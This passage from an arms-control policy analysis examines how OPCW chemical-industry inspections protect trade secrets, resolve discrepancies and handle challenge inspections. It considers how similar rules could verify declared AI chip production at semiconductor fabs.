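The U.S. Code prohibits sending samples taken during inspections in the United States to laboratories outside the country. In 2006 the United States had two designated laboratories, one run by the Army and the other at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons.

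The ban on taking samples off site protects trade secrets, which blinded software cannot do once a sample has left. A well-equipped foreign laboratory could work out from a sample's impurities how a company makes its product, and the company might never find out. Companies that also do military work have another reason to keep samples on site.

The drawback is that the inspected government's own laboratories would have to decide whether its declaration was false. Other countries might not believe a clean result, however good the chemists were. Having OPCW staff watch the analysis would help, but the laboratory would still not be independent.

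Other countries also could not copy the ban without weakening the system. The OPCW requires two laboratories, and with 30 laboratories in 25 countries, at most five countries can have two or more. If every government kept its samples at home, nearly all of them could not meet the requirement. The ban has probably mattered little so far, since teams on all 13 trial inspections did their analysis at the plant or within two hours' drive. It would matter most if an American sample ever produced an alarming result.

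### Matching a chip to a declared design

The OPCW can record a nerve-agent precursor's signature years before an inspector comes across it, so a match in a chemical plant is a warning sign. A new AI chip has no signature until engineers design it, so a fab inspectorate could not list every forbidden chip in advance. It would have to list the declared designs instead and treat any chip that matched none of them as a warning sign.

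Inspectors could photograph a die (a single chip on a wafer) through a microscope. Software would compare the layout with reference images made from the declared mask files and report only "match" or "no match", so inspectors would not need to see the design. Inspectors could use the machines fabs already have for comparing printed patterns with design files to find defects, much as the OPCW can use a plant's own instrument if the instrument meets the inspection team's criteria. They would first need to test the machine with a die that does not match any declared design, because a company could set it to report a match every time.

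This test would help most where a wafer count fails, when a company records AI chips as another customer's product. Other questions would need other evidence:

| Question | Could a match test answer it? |
|---|---|
| Is this die one of the declared designs? | Yes |
| Is this lot the product that its record names? | Yes |
| Does this mask belong to a declared set? | Yes |
| Did the fab make more chips than it declared? | No, inspectors would need wafer counts and machine logs |
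| Who will receive the chips? | No, inspectors would need shipping and sales records |
| How powerful will the finished chips be? | Not reliably, because one design can become several products |

The fourth question is the most important, because every die in an undeclared run of a declared design would pass a match test. Nvidia's A100 and A800 illustrate the last question. Nvidia made both from the same die design, so a match test could not tell the restricted A100 from the A800, which Nvidia was allowed to export.

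Serial numbers could help inspectors find some undeclared chips without measuring a fab's total output. Many advanced chips can carry a unique number that the manufacturer writes into the silicon. If fabs had to register the number of every declared chip, an inspector in a data centre could check whether a particular chip was on the register. But manufacturers usually write these numbers during testing, often at another company's factory, and a cheat could leave a number out or use it twice.

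Sampling at a fab would also produce false alarms, because customers revise their designs, test wafers carry patterns that never become products, and a half-finished wafer looks different from a finished one. The reference library would need images of several stages of each design, and companies would have to update it before starting a revised version. It could become large, since TSMC says it made nearly 12,000 different products in 2023 across all its fabs. The library would also be valuable to a thief, so it should stay at the fab under joint seal, like the jointly held portion of a chemical sample.

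Sampling covers much less of a fab than of a chemical plant. Liquids mix, so a few millilitres can reveal a contaminant anywhere in a well-stirred tank, and residues can remain after the product has gone. A die usually reveals only what is on its wafer and probably on the rest of its lot. Once an undeclared lot leaves the fab, the machines hold no physical trace of its design. Inspectors might find the masks if the company had kept them, but otherwise they would have to rely on the machine logs.

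Inspectors would rarely need to take a chip away, because they could photograph the die in the fab. This would avoid most of the dispute over sending samples abroad. If they needed physical evidence, they could seal several dies that had failed their electrical tests. A defective die normally has the same layout as a working one, and the company could not sell it at full price anyway. To check the results, inspectors could bring an independent microscope to the fab.

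## Protecting trade secrets during inspections

Inspectors who read a batch log or test a sample can learn things unrelated to chemical weapons, such as how a company makes its product so cheaply or who buys it. Competitors would value this information, and some inspectors come from countries where those competitors are based. The Convention therefore has rules to protect confidential business information, meaning the trade secrets and commercial data an inspection might expose.

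The basic rules are in the OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information*, usually called the Confidentiality Annex. According to the *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention*, the annex is as legally binding as the Convention's own articles. The OPCW (2017) sets out the details in its policy on confidentiality, under which a government may not use secrecy to conceal a violation. The government must show that a plant complies, though it has some choice over how.

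### Before the visit

The Confidentiality Annex allows inspectors to request only the information they need to fulfil their mandate. For example, an inspector checking a declared output of 5,000 tonnes of pesticide can ask for production totals but has no reason to ask what the pesticide costs to make.

All OPCW staff sign secrecy agreements that cover their employment and the five years after it. The Annex separately forbids them to disclose confidential information after they leave, with no time limit. However, neither the Annex nor the policy bars former inspectors from taking jobs with chemical companies.

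The OPCW must give a government at least 30 days' notice before letting an employee see confidential information about that country. For inspectors, the notice proposing them for the job counts as this notice, and the government can reject them at that point. If governments reject so many people that the OPCW runs short of inspectors, the Director-General can take the matter to the Executive Council.

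BIS tells American firms that they must identify their own secrets, because the government's escorts will treat information as confidential only if the company has pointed it out. An inexperienced small firm that has never listed its secrets could therefore leave them unprotected.

A facility agreement settles many of these questions in advance. Schedule 2 sites normally get one after their first inspection, unless the government and the OPCW agree that they don't need it. Schedule 3 sites and OCPFs get one only if the government asks. Under the Confidentiality Annex, each agreement must specify:

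- which areas inspectors may enter and how much they may do there;
- how the site will store confidential documents;
- how inspectors may take and analyse samples;
- which records they may read and which instruments they may use.

The Australian Government (1994) gave these agreements force in domestic law through an act that requires each inspection plan to be consistent with the site's facility agreement. Agreements also need updating. For example, the OPCW's *Report of the 111th Session of the Executive Council* (2026) lists changes to the arrangement for a Schedule 1 laboratory run by Australia's defence science agency in Melbourne.

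### During the visit

Managed access is a set of rules that let a host shield sensitive items while giving inspectors enough to judge compliance. The rules matter most in challenge inspections, but hosts use the same techniques on routine visits. BIS recommends that companies cover sensitive equipment, log off computers, remove papers from areas on the tour and black out unrelated parts of records. A company can also limit how many inspectors enter a particular room.

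Random selective access is useful when a company has many similar items and does not want inspectors to see them all. Suppose a plant has 200 batch records and the company lets inspectors choose any 20, so 90 percent of the records stay private. If the company had falsified 20 records, the inspectors would have about an 89 percent chance of picking at least one of them. If it had falsified only two, the chance would be 19 percent. The technique therefore protects secrets well but is likely to miss small-scale cheating.

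Government escorts have to balance two duties. India's CWC National Authority instructs its escort officers to protect the plant's confidential information and to make sure the inspection fulfils its mandate. These duties conflict when inspectors ask to look behind a cover.

The host takes any photographs, but inspectors can ask for another if the first does not show what they requested. Photographs, plans and other documents that inspectors need only for that site can stay locked up there. According to the OPCW policy, the most sensitive papers are handled this way in most inspections. For example, inspectors read a process diagram at the plant, return it and leave without a copy.

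Inspectors can also carry information out by accident. The policy treats dust, filters, clothing and the inspectors' own equipment as possible sources, because a laboratory could analyse residue from them. A host can therefore ask the team to clean its instruments, change clothes or leave personal items outside a sensitive area. As a last resort, the team can leave a piece of equipment behind.

The host government may not object to including information in the inspectors' findings if the two sides have discussed it fully and the team still considers it relevant to compliance. Inspectors may not record anything they learn by chance that is irrelevant to compliance.

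### Hiding a catalyst recipe

Suppose a company makes an unscheduled plastic additive using a catalyst it developed over ten years. The catalyst speeds up the reaction and reduces waste, and competitors do not know its composition. Inspectors want to confirm that the plant makes no scheduled chemicals, and the company wants to keep the recipe secret.

The company tells the escorts about the catalyst before the team arrives. Staff cover the label on the catalyst's feed vessel, log off the screen that displays the reactor's temperature, and replace the catalyst's name in the batch logs with a code. They leave the raw materials, products and waste visible:

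| One batch | Tonnes | Visible to inspectors? |
|---|---|---|
| Raw materials in | 10.10 | Yes |
| Catalyst in | 0.02 | No |
| Product out | 9.60 | Yes |
| Waste out | 0.52 | Yes |

The inspectors see 10.10 tonnes going in and 10.12 coming out. The difference of about 0.2 percent is smaller than the error of many flow meters, so hiding the catalyst barely affects the material balance.

The covered vessel is harder for inspectors to accept, because it could contain an ingredient for something else. The company can show the vessel's size and let inspectors trace the outside of the pipe from the vessel to the reactor. It can also offer samples from the vessel and the reactor outlet for analysis in blinded mode. If the catalyst is a metal salt, the inspectors' usual instrument would not detect it anyway, because metal salts do not vaporise in the instrument's heated tube.

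If neither sample produces a match, the inspectors can report that they found no scheduled chemicals, without mentioning the recipe. They have good evidence about the batch they sampled but weaker evidence about earlier ones, since the plant could have made something else last month and cleaned the equipment. They would have the same problem even if the company had told them everything about the catalyst.

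A competitor who saw these figures would still learn that about 95 percent of the raw material ends up as product. This would show how good the catalyst is and might encourage the competitor to look for a similar one, but it would not reveal the recipe. The company could protect the figure by letting inspectors read the batch logs without copying them.

### After the visit

Information that leaves the site gets one of three labels under the OPCW policy, depending on how much damage a leak could do:

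| Level | Possible damage | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted | Some harm to a country, a company or the Convention | Routine confidential letters, general reports on inspection results |
| Protected | Substantial harm | Inspection reports, facility agreements, unpublished information about production processes |
| Highly protected | Serious harm | Process diagrams, site photographs, samples and their results, customer lists with quantities sold |

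Governments choose the confidentiality level for information they provide, including their declarations. If a host shows inspectors something sensitive without specifying a level, the inspectors must treat it as highly protected. A label lasts indefinitely unless the government sets an end date or agrees to a change. For example, the OPCW still calls one of the eight countries that have declared chemical weapons "a State Party" because that country asked it to treat its name as highly protected. News reports have long identified the country as South Korea.

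OPCW staff of any rank need a work-related reason to read a file, and for highly protected material they also need written permission for each case. The OPCW records who opened a file and when. An employee who wants to copy a highly protected document must normally get a senior colleague's consent and number each copy. The Secretariat also files information under codes instead of plant names where it can, so that a stolen page would not immediately identify the factory.

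The Confidentiality Annex requires the Secretariat to routinely give every State Party the others' declarations and general reports on the results of inspections, because countries agreed to the ban on the understanding that they could check on one another. This routine sharing does not include reports on individual inspections. Governments must protect what they receive, but a company's declared data can still reach officials in countries where its competitors operate.

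Publication is much more restricted. The OPCW can publish general information that does not concern any particular country, but it needs a country's consent to publish anything about that country. Removing a document's confidential label does not by itself make the document public. The Executive Council or the yearly conference can decide to share confidential information with an outside body in a few cases, such as when referring a violation to the United Nations.

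### What happens after an alleged breach

A breach is any unauthorised disclosure, even if it was unintended and harmed no one. The policy also covers carelessness that creates a clear risk of disclosure. An inspector who left a highly protected file on a train would break the rules even if nobody read it.

The Director-General must investigate if a government alleges a breach or if there are sufficient signs of one. The policy gives companies no right to demand an investigation, so a firm that suspects a leak has to persuade its government to act. The Director-General first checks whether the evidence would support a case if it were true. If it would, and the breach affects a country's interests, the Director-General informs the Executive Council. The OPCW can suspend an employee or withdraw access to files during the investigation. If the investigation takes more than three months, the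 Director-General should issue a progress report.

An OPCW employee who breaks the confidentiality rules faces disciplinary action. The OPCW can bar former staff from future employment or take away some of their financial benefits. Staff normally have immunity from prosecution for their official work, but the Director-General can waive it after a serious breach if the investigation has identified the person responsible and the leak has caused damage. A national court can then try the case.

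Disputes between a government and the OPCW over a breach of confidentiality go to the Confidentiality Commission. It has 20 members, four from each of the OPCW's five regions, who serve as individuals and don't represent their governments. The Commission tries mediation first. If that fails, it writes a report with nonbinding recommendations. It can make a binding decision only if the dispute is between two States Parties and both agree to accept the result.

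These protections do not compensate a company for a lost secret. Under the Confidentiality Annex, the OPCW is not liable for breaches by its staff. The legal article *OPCW Responsibility vis-à-vis Breaches of Confidentiality by its Staff* describes this as different from how other international organisations treat staff violations. The policy leaves compensation to each country. The United States allows companies to sue the federal government for harm caused by OPCW inspectors, and the government can then try to recover the money from those responsible. In a country without such a law, a company might have to sue the inspector, who probably could not pay for a stolen process worth tens of millions of dollars.

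### The record so far

Chemical companies feared that inspectors would pass their process conditions, customer lists and costs to competitors. Opponents of the treaty raised the same concern in 1997, when the US Senate debated ratification. The Office of Technology Assessment had been less worried.

The OPCW has carried out several thousand industry inspections, and there is no publicly known case of an inspector giving a company's secrets to a competitor. This is encouraging, but a company whose recipe has leaked may see a competitor's product improve without ever learning why. A company that did trace a leak to an inspection might also prefer to keep quiet.

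The Director-General must report breaches, alleged breaches and lost documents to governments every year. The Council considered the report on 2025, dated 3 February 2026, at its March session. The OPCW's *Report of the Thirtieth Session of the Conference of the States Parties* (2025) notes a separate report by the Confidentiality Commission. The confidentiality entries in the Council's and Conference's records mention no breach or dispute, but they only note the reports without summarising them. *Twenty Seventh Annual Meeting of the Confidentiality Commission* (2025), the OPCW Deputy Director-General's opening statement at the October 2025 meeting, describes the Commission's role and membership and mentions no past cases. The Commission does not appear to have settled a dispute in public.

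The best-known breach involved the OPCW's investigation of a chlorine attack in Douma, Syria, not an industry inspection. Internal documents from the investigation leaked in 2019. In February 2020 the OPCW published the results of an inquiry, which concluded that two former inspectors had broken the confidentiality rules. The two men disputed how the organisation had handled the evidence. The case shows that secrecy agreements do not stop people who are determined to speak, although an inspector who disagrees with a report has a very different motive from one who sells a trade secret.

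Foreign intelligence services have also targeted the OPCW. In April 2018, Dutch officials caught four Russian military intelligence officers near its headquarters with Wi-Fi hacking equipment hidden in the boot of a hired car. The Netherlands expelled them and later said they had planned to go on to Spiez Laboratory in Switzerland, which analyses samples for the OPCW. They were more likely seeking information about the Salisbury poisoning than trade secrets, but a successful intrusion might have exposed both. The OPCW now has a special fund for cybersecurity and the security of its buildings.

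### What a foundry has to hide

A foundry's secrets are similar in kind to a chemical company's, but it has more of them and many belong to its customers.

| Secret | At a chemical plant | At a foundry | Do inspectors need it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe | Catalyst, temperature, pressure | Machine settings for about a thousand steps | No |
| Equipment | Reactor types and layout | Models, numbers and layout of machines | Partly, to estimate capacity |
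| Efficiency | Share of raw material that becomes product | Share of chips that work | No, if they count wafers |
| Product | Unreleased chemicals | Customers' unreleased chip designs | Only whether a chip matches a declared design |
| Sales | Customers and quantities | Each customer's orders, months before launch | Partly, to trace shipments |

Inspectors would learn little about recipes by walking through a fab, because the important settings are in software and the machines are closed. Production records are the greater risk. A full lot history lists every step in order, which would be very useful to a company trying to catch up, even without the settings.

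A filter could work much as blinded mode does for chemical samples. It would show inspectors each lot's number, its masks, and which machines it passed through and when, but hide the recipe names and settings. Inspectors could also look only at the lithography steps, which would leave out most of each lot's history but still show how many patterned layers a chip has. Inspectors would need to test the filter, since a company could use it to hide lots as well as recipes.

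Rules like the OPCW's would give a fab's foreign customers and their governments no say in how the customers' secrets are protected. If inspectors visited a TSMC fab in Taiwan that was making an unreleased processor for an American company, Taiwan's authorities would choose the secrecy level and decide which inspectors to reject. Custom chemical manufacturers also hold their customers' secrets, but on a much smaller scale than TSMC, which reported 528 customers in 2023. A fab agreement could let a customer's home government object to particular inspectors, though with so many customers this might leave few inspectors to send.

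The timing of orders is also sensitive. An inspector could learn from the wafers in production that a company had doubled its order for AI chips, long before investors found out. The OPCW's definition of a breach can include using information for personal gain, which would cover an inspector who bought shares based on what they learned during a visit. A fab inspectorate should also ban its staff from trading shares in chip companies.

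### Whether the chemical safeguards would be enough

There is a reasonable case that the Convention's protections for trade secrets would also work in chip fabs. Inspectors mainly need to count wafers and match designs, so a foundry could hide its manufacturing recipes without weakening the inspection, just as a chemical company can hide its catalyst. A stolen recipe is also hard to use without the right machines and experienced engineers. Foundries already admit engineers from equipment makers such as ASML and Applied Materials, which also service competitors' machines.

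Employees are probably a greater risk than inspectors would be. In August 2025, Taiwanese prosecutors charged three former TSMC engineers with stealing secrets about its 2-nanometre process. They said one had joined the equipment maker Tokyo Electron and asked the other two, who were then still at TSMC, for the information. An inspector who was escorted and had no camera, in a fab where screens were covered, would have much less opportunity to take secrets.

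The main counterargument is that chip fabs' secrets are worth more than chemical plants'. SMIC agreed to pay TSMC $175 million in 2005 and $200 million in 2009 to settle claims that it had used stolen trade secrets. The OPCW's annual budget has been below €100 million in recent years, so an inspectorate of that size could not compensate a foundry for a serious leak even if it accepted liability.

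Governments, like companies, want these secrets. The United States restricts exports of advanced chipmaking technology to China and can treat showing such technology to a foreign national as an export. A Chinese inspector in an Arizona fab, or an American one in Shanghai, would face much more suspicion than a chemist inspecting a soap factory. Each government might reject the other's inspectors, and each would then doubt the results of inspections its own citizens had not witnessed.

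Some of the OPCW's protections would also be weaker at a fab:

- **Rare visits.** An average OCPF goes decades between visits, but fab inspectors might come every few weeks and would gradually learn how the factory was changing.
- **Coded files.** With only about a dozen advanced fabs, anyone who knows the industry could identify a site from its monthly output, even if its name were missing.
- **Five-year secrecy agreements.** TSMC began mass production at the 7-nanometre node in 2018, and SMIC was making similar chips by 2022. In 2023, a recipe from 2018 would still have been useful to a company trying to improve its process.
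- **Shared declarations.** If every government received a count of wafers for each mask set, they would all know how many chips each foundry was making of each design.

Most of these weaknesses concern what the inspectorate stores and shares, not what an inspector can see on a tour. An agreement could therefore use the OPCW's on-site rules with modest changes, such as barring staff from working for a chip company for several years after they leave the inspectorate, but it would need stricter rules for data. Lot histories could stay at the fab under joint seal, like the design images, while the inspectorate's headquarters kept only the digital fingerprints and the results of each check. Other governments would receive national totals and a statement of whether each fab's figures had matched.

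Governments would have to accept less information about one another than they get under the Convention. A country that suspected a rival's fab could not examine the fab's detailed declaration and would have to trust the inspectorate's conclusion. Foundries would probably insist on this arrangement, and their host governments would have good reason to support it. But the inspectorate's independence would then matter much more than the OPCW's does in routine industry inspections.

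## Resolving discrepancies and acting on suspicion

The OPCW carried out 200 Article VI inspections in 2024. More than half found something missing from a declaration, but none produced the most serious kind of finding, an "uncertainty".

| Finding | Inspections in 2024 | Share of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | 0 | 0% |
| Issue requiring further attention | 11 | 5.5% |
| Recommendation to add information to the declaration | 108 | 54% |
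| OCPF not inspectable, because of a declaration error | 3 | 1.5% |

Part II of the Verification Annex requires the Director-General to ask the government to clarify any uncertainty left by an inspection. If the government can't, or if the facts suggest a violation, the Director-General must inform the Executive Council without delay. No industry inspection in 2024 started that process.

The typical problem was an incomplete declaration. The OPCW's annual report gives no details of the 11 issues requiring further attention and mentions no undeclared production in its account of the year's industry inspections.

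Governments and the Technical Secretariat settle most of these matters by letter. In the United States, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Notification, Duration and Frequency of Inspections* (2014) gives a company at least seven working days to comment on the final report. BIS then sends the company a letter listing what it still has to do, such as amend its declaration.

The Secretariat can return early to a Schedule 2 site to follow up a problem. It is unlikely to do so at an OCPF, because a recent inspection lowers the site's A15 score even if inspectors left a question unresolved.

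*Compliance Management under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Trapp, 2019) describes this approach as cooperative by design. Trapp, a chemist, advised the treaty's negotiators and later worked at the OPCW for 13 years. At the end of 1999, almost a third of countries' initial declarations were still missing, and the United States had been late with its industry declaration because it had not yet passed the necessary law. The OPCW called such failures "implementation deficiencies" rather than "non-compliance" and sent people to help.

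This works well with a government that wants to comply but lacks staff or laws, but much less well with one that would rather not answer. In November 2018, inspectors detected a Schedule 2 chemical at a Syrian military research centre. The Secretariat pursued the matter mostly by correspondence, and when inspectors raised it again at the site six years later, they got no new technical information.

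Even honest governments leave many discrepancies unresolved. Declarations for 2023 included 807 transfers of Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals above the declaration threshold. The exporting and importing countries' figures disagreed for 567 of them, or 70 percent.

### Asking another government to explain

*Article IX* of the Chemical Weapons Convention sets out a separate procedure for a government that suspects another of cheating. Whenever possible, it should first try to settle the matter directly with the other government, which has ten days to send an explanation. The two can also agree to an inspection between themselves.

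The suspicious government can also go through the Executive Council:

1. The Council forwards the question within 24 hours.
2. The accused government has ten days to reply, and the Council passes on the answer within another 24 hours.
3. If the answer is inadequate, the government that asked can request a further clarification. The Council may have the Director-General set up a group of experts to examine the available information.
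4. If that fails too, the government can request a special session of the Council. After 60 days without a resolution, it can request a special session of all States Parties.

A government can also ask the Council to help clear up doubts about its own conduct. None of these steps allows an inspection without the accused government's agreement.

Several governments have recently used the Council route. In May 2025 the United States announced that Sudan's government had used chemical weapons the year before, during the country's civil war. Sudan denied the accusation. Mauritania, rather than the United States, made the formal request on 4 June, and Chad and Benin followed within two weeks. In its *Note Verbale* (2025), the Permanent Mission of Mauritania to the OPCW asked the Council to consider other countries' reports of chemical weapons use in Sudan.

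Council members had Sudan's reply by 23 June. According to the OPCW's *Report of the 109th Session of the Executive Council* (2025), the Council noted the requests and the reply in July and decided to "remain seized of the matter", which means keeping it on the agenda. It was still there in March 2026, when, according to the OPCW, the Director-General told the Council that nobody had sent a sufficiently substantiated request for further action and that the Secretariat had no authority to act on its own initiative.

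The second case concerns Alexei Navalny, the Russian opposition leader who died in prison in 2024. In February 2026, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom said that samples from his body showed he had been poisoned with epibatidine, a toxin first found in a South American frog. Russia rejects the accusation. The five countries filed a joint request for clarification on 5 March, and the OPCW forwarded it to Russia the same day. The Council discussed it the following week and again decided to keep the matter under consideration. Its session closed on 13 March, two days before Russia's reply was due.

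### How a challenge inspection works

Any State Party can request a challenge inspection of any place in another State Party's territory or under that party's control, without first seeking clarification. It must send the request to the Council and the Director-General at the same time, name the site, and give the information behind its suspicion.

The treaty gives the Council 12 hours to stop the inspection, though Trapp gives the limit as 24. The Council may stop it only if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the Convention's scope, and if three-quarters of all its members (31 of 41) vote to do so. Neither the country making the request nor the one facing inspection may vote. If both sit on the Council, 39 members remain, and the inspection goes ahead if at least nine of them abstain or vote against stopping it.

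This rule makes a challenge inspection hard to block. The Council's other decisions on matters of substance need a two-thirds majority, or 28 votes. If a challenge inspection needed 28 votes in favour, 14 governments could block it by abstaining.

Part X of the Verification Annex sets the timetable, counted here from the moment the team lands:

| Deadline | Step |
|---|---|
| At least 12 hours before landing | The Director-General sends the request to the country facing inspection |
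| 12 hours after landing | The host starts recording vehicles that leave the site |
| 24 hours | The host accepts the requested perimeter or proposes another |
| 36 hours | The team reaches the site's perimeter |
| 108 hours | The host gives access inside the requested perimeter |
| 84 hours after access begins | The inspection ends, unless the host agrees to extend it |

The country requesting the inspection draws the perimeter, which is the boundary of the area to be inspected. The host can propose a different perimeter, but it must enclose the whole original area. If the two sides still disagree after 72 hours at the site, the host's version is used. The inspection team and the host negotiate how much inspectors will see inside the perimeter under managed access.

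In a challenge inspection, the host can keep inspectors out for up to 120 hours (five days) after receiving notice. A soap factory gets the same notice of a routine inspection. The main difference is that someone watches the gates of the challenged site for most of those five days.

The final report assesses how well the host cooperated and, unlike a routine inspection report, goes to every State Party. The Council then considers whether a violation occurred and whether the request was abusive. If the request was abusive, the Council can consider making the requesting country pay some of the inspection's cost.

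American law adds its own obstacles. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), a facility has four hours to consent to a challenge inspection, as it does for a routine one. Without consent, the government needs a criminal search warrant, which requires probable cause. The Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998 also lets the President refuse any inspection that may threaten national security. The Convention contains no such exception, so a refusal would put the United States in breach.

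### Why nobody has requested one

No country has requested a challenge inspection since the Convention entered into force in 1997. The Secretariat trains for one every year and reports to the Council on its readiness.

Governments' reluctance to make public accusations can't fully explain why none has requested a challenge inspection, though it is the usual explanation. The United States repeatedly accused Iran of violating the Convention, and Cuba accused the United States of violating it at Guantanamo Bay, but neither accuser requested an inspection. Trapp points out that governments also feared a failed first attempt would damage the procedure itself. Every year without an inspection probably makes the first look like a bigger step.

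Fear of retaliation is harder to test, because a government that stays quiet for this reason is unlikely to say so. The American rules are at least consistent with this explanation, since Congress wanted a way to keep inspectors out of sensitive sites. But retaliation should worry countries with secret laboratories and large chemical industries much more than it worries Mauritania, Chad or Benin, which also stopped at a request for clarification.

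I would expect the fear of an inconclusive result to matter more.

A challenge inspection needs a specific site, and samples from a victim's body do not show which laboratory made the poison. Five days is also long enough to empty a small laboratory. If inspectors then found nothing, the accused government could present the result as proof of innocence, and the accuser might have exposed an intelligence source without gaining anything.

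Governments have also had other channels for acting on suspicion. In Syria, the Director-General set up one team to investigate reported attacks and another to check the country's declaration, both with the Syrian government's consent. After the Salisbury poisoning, the United Kingdom ran a criminal investigation and asked the OPCW to confirm the identity of the agent. These arrangements were quicker to agree on, but Trapp notes that nobody had negotiated the teams' procedures or standards of proof in advance, so Syria and Russia could attack both.

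The voting rule was probably not the main obstacle, and the best evidence is that a stronger power also went unused. In 2013 the Council told the Secretariat to inspect any site that a State Party linked to Syria's chemical weapons programme, unless the Director-General considered it unwarranted or consultations settled the matter. The Council kept no power to stop such an inspection, yet Trapp found that no government had ever invoked this power.

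Some writers think governments should make the first request for a challenge inspection. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the United States and its allies should have requested one in April 2018 instead of launching airstrikes. The Arms Control Association (2021) also urged governments to set a precedent. But most of the public disputes have concerned the use of chemical weapons or old military programmes, so they offer little guidance on how governments would treat a suspicion about a working commercial plant, the case that matters for fabs.

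### Telling a miscount from an undeclared run

A fab inspectorate would find many harmless discrepancies. If its 100 or so visits a year went like the OPCW's in 2024, about 54 would end with a correction to the declaration and five or six with an open issue. It could not treat all of these as suspected cheating, but it could make an extra visit for each open issue.

Suppose a fab's records list 61,500 wafers in production, but a count gives 61,900. The extra 400 would fill 16 pods and could yield 24,000 large AI chips, before subtracting defective ones. The company says staff recorded 16 lots as scrap on the last day of the quarter but have not yet destroyed them.

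Inspectors can check this story in an hour or two. The wafers should be in the scrap store, with ID codes that match the scrap records, and the lithography machines' logs should show no work on them after the scrap date. If the company says instead that it started the lots last night and has not logged them yet, the wafers should have hardly any layers.

A bookkeeping error usually affects one set of records, and the others show what happened. An undeclared run leaves unexplained wafers and machine time, and sometimes unexplained masks. Inspectors should therefore worry more about a small gap that several independent records confirm than about a large one in a single spreadsheet.

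They also have to settle the question before the wafers leave. The Convention's 60 days is two-thirds of the time a wafer spends in production, so a run that inspectors found halfway through could be finished and shipped before governments met. Evidence can also be moved during a delay. In Syria, OPCW staff learned in August 2025 of 75 undeclared cylinders at a military base but could not visit safely until late January 2026. Syrian officials then told them that the cylinders had gone to a scrapyard in December.

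A fab agreement could let the company keep processing disputed lots but forbid it to ship them until inspectors had resolved the dispute. An honest company would lose little, because most of these lots would have weeks of processing left anyway.

### Who should be able to order an extra visit

The Convention leaves this decision to governments, and as a result nobody uses the procedure. The alternative is to let the inspectorate decide. In nuclear inspections, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) can ask for a "special inspection" on its own initiative, but it has rarely done so. Romania invited one in 1992, after its communist government had fallen. In 1993 the IAEA demanded one in North Korea, which refused and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

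The IAEA makes much more use of a milder power called complementary access. In countries that have accepted it, inspectors can visit additional locations at 24 hours' notice, or sometimes two hours' notice, to check that a declaration is complete. They do this routinely, so a visit does not amount to an accusation. This suggests that an inspectorate needs a kind of visit that is ordinary enough to use, as well as the authority to act.

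Three triggers would suit a declared fab:

- **An unexplained gap.** If a fab could not account for more than, say, 100 wafers within ten days, a visit would follow automatically. Nobody would have to decide whether to offend the host government.
- **The inspectorate's own judgement.** Its head could order a few extra visits a year without giving reasons. Fabs would already expect a random visit every few weeks, so outsiders could not tell the two apart.
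- **The host's invitation.** A government could ask for a visit to clear a fab of suspicion, much as a State Party can ask the Council to clarify its own case.

The automatic trigger is the most important because the head of an inspectorate depends on governments for money and reappointment, and might hesitate to send a team to a powerful country's largest fab. A fixed threshold removes that choice. Companies would learn to keep each gap just below the threshold, so inspectors would also need to add up small gaps over a year.

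Governments would still need something like a challenge inspection for suspected secret fabs, since the other triggers apply only to declared fabs. The voting rule would have to change if the governing body were small. If only Taiwan, the United States, South Korea, Ireland and China had seats, stopping an inspection would take four votes, but only three members could vote because the accuser and the accused would be excluded.

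The agreement should also specify what happens when a government refuses a visit. Three of the main fab sites are in the United States, where a law like the 1998 act would let the President turn inspectors away. The inspectorate could report any refusal to all members within a day and count the disputed wafers as undeclared AI chips until it got access. A government could still refuse a visit to protect a secret, but refusing would not resolve the discrepancy.

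## Judging whether the inspections work

Industry inspections could succeed by catching a government making weapons, by deterring governments that fear exposure, or by giving governments more reason to trust one another. Only catching a government leaves direct evidence of success, because deterrence leaves nothing to detect and governments can have confidence in a system that misses violations.

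### The odds of a useful visit

According to Gulay and Forman, the OPCW's 2015 budget covered 169 inspections, enough for just under 4 percent of the 4,278 inspectable OCPF sites. If every site had the same odds of inspection each year, a site's chance of going ten years without a visit would be (1 − 169/4,278)^10, or about 67 percent.

A visit exposes cheating only if the inspectors notice it. Suppose a plant cheats continuously for ten years and each visit has a fixed chance of exposing it. Multiplying the yearly odds of a visit by that chance gives the yearly odds of detection, which then add up over the decade:

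| Chance that a visit exposes the cheating | Detection within one year | Detection within ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4.0% | 33% |
| 50% | 2.0% | 18% |
| 20% | 0.8% | 8% |
| 10% | 0.4% | 4% |
| 5% | 0.2% | 2% |

At the lower end of the table, doubling the chance that each visit exposes cheating helps about as much as doubling the number of visits.

A row closer to 10 percent than to 50 percent seems plausible, but this is a guess. More than half of the industry inspections in 2024 found something missing from a declaration, so inspectors are good at noticing clerical errors. They probably do much worse against a government that has prepared for them, because an OCPF gets five days' notice, can withhold records and rarely has to give a sample.

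The assumption that a plant cheats continuously for ten years also favors the inspections. If a plant made a nerve agent precursor for three months and then stopped, the chance of an inspection during those months would be about 1 percent.

Equal odds of inspection are a simplification too, because the OPCW is more likely to inspect some sites than others. A government that wanted to cheat could choose a site with a low chance of inspection. By April 2015 inspectors had visited about 1,400 OCPFs, according to *Verification* (2015), a report by a working group of the OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board. That left roughly 2,900 unvisited sites, and the lowest-priority third of them shared about seven visits a year. Each of those sites had around a 0.7 percent chance of being inspected in a given year, or 7 percent over ten years.

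Coverage has fallen since then. At the 2024 rate of 137 inspections for 4,441 sites, the ten-year chance of a visit is 27 percent.

### What inspectors have caught

The OPCW has carried out several thousand routine industry inspections, but none is publicly known to have exposed a chemical weapons programme. Jonathan Tucker, an American specialist in chemical and biological weapons, reviewed the first decade of inspections in *Verifying the Chemical Weapons Ban*, shortly before the treaty's tenth anniversary in 2007. He credits the Convention with attracting more than 180 members and getting six of them to declare stockpiles, but he mentions no case of a routine industry inspection exposing a weapons programme.

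The Convention's clearest achievement is the destruction of all 72,304 tonnes of chemical weapons that governments declared, which the Arms Control Association calls testimony to its success. But those governments had told the OPCW where the weapons were. Inspectors confirmed the amounts and watched the destruction, which is very different from finding something a government wants to hide.

### Syria's hidden weapons

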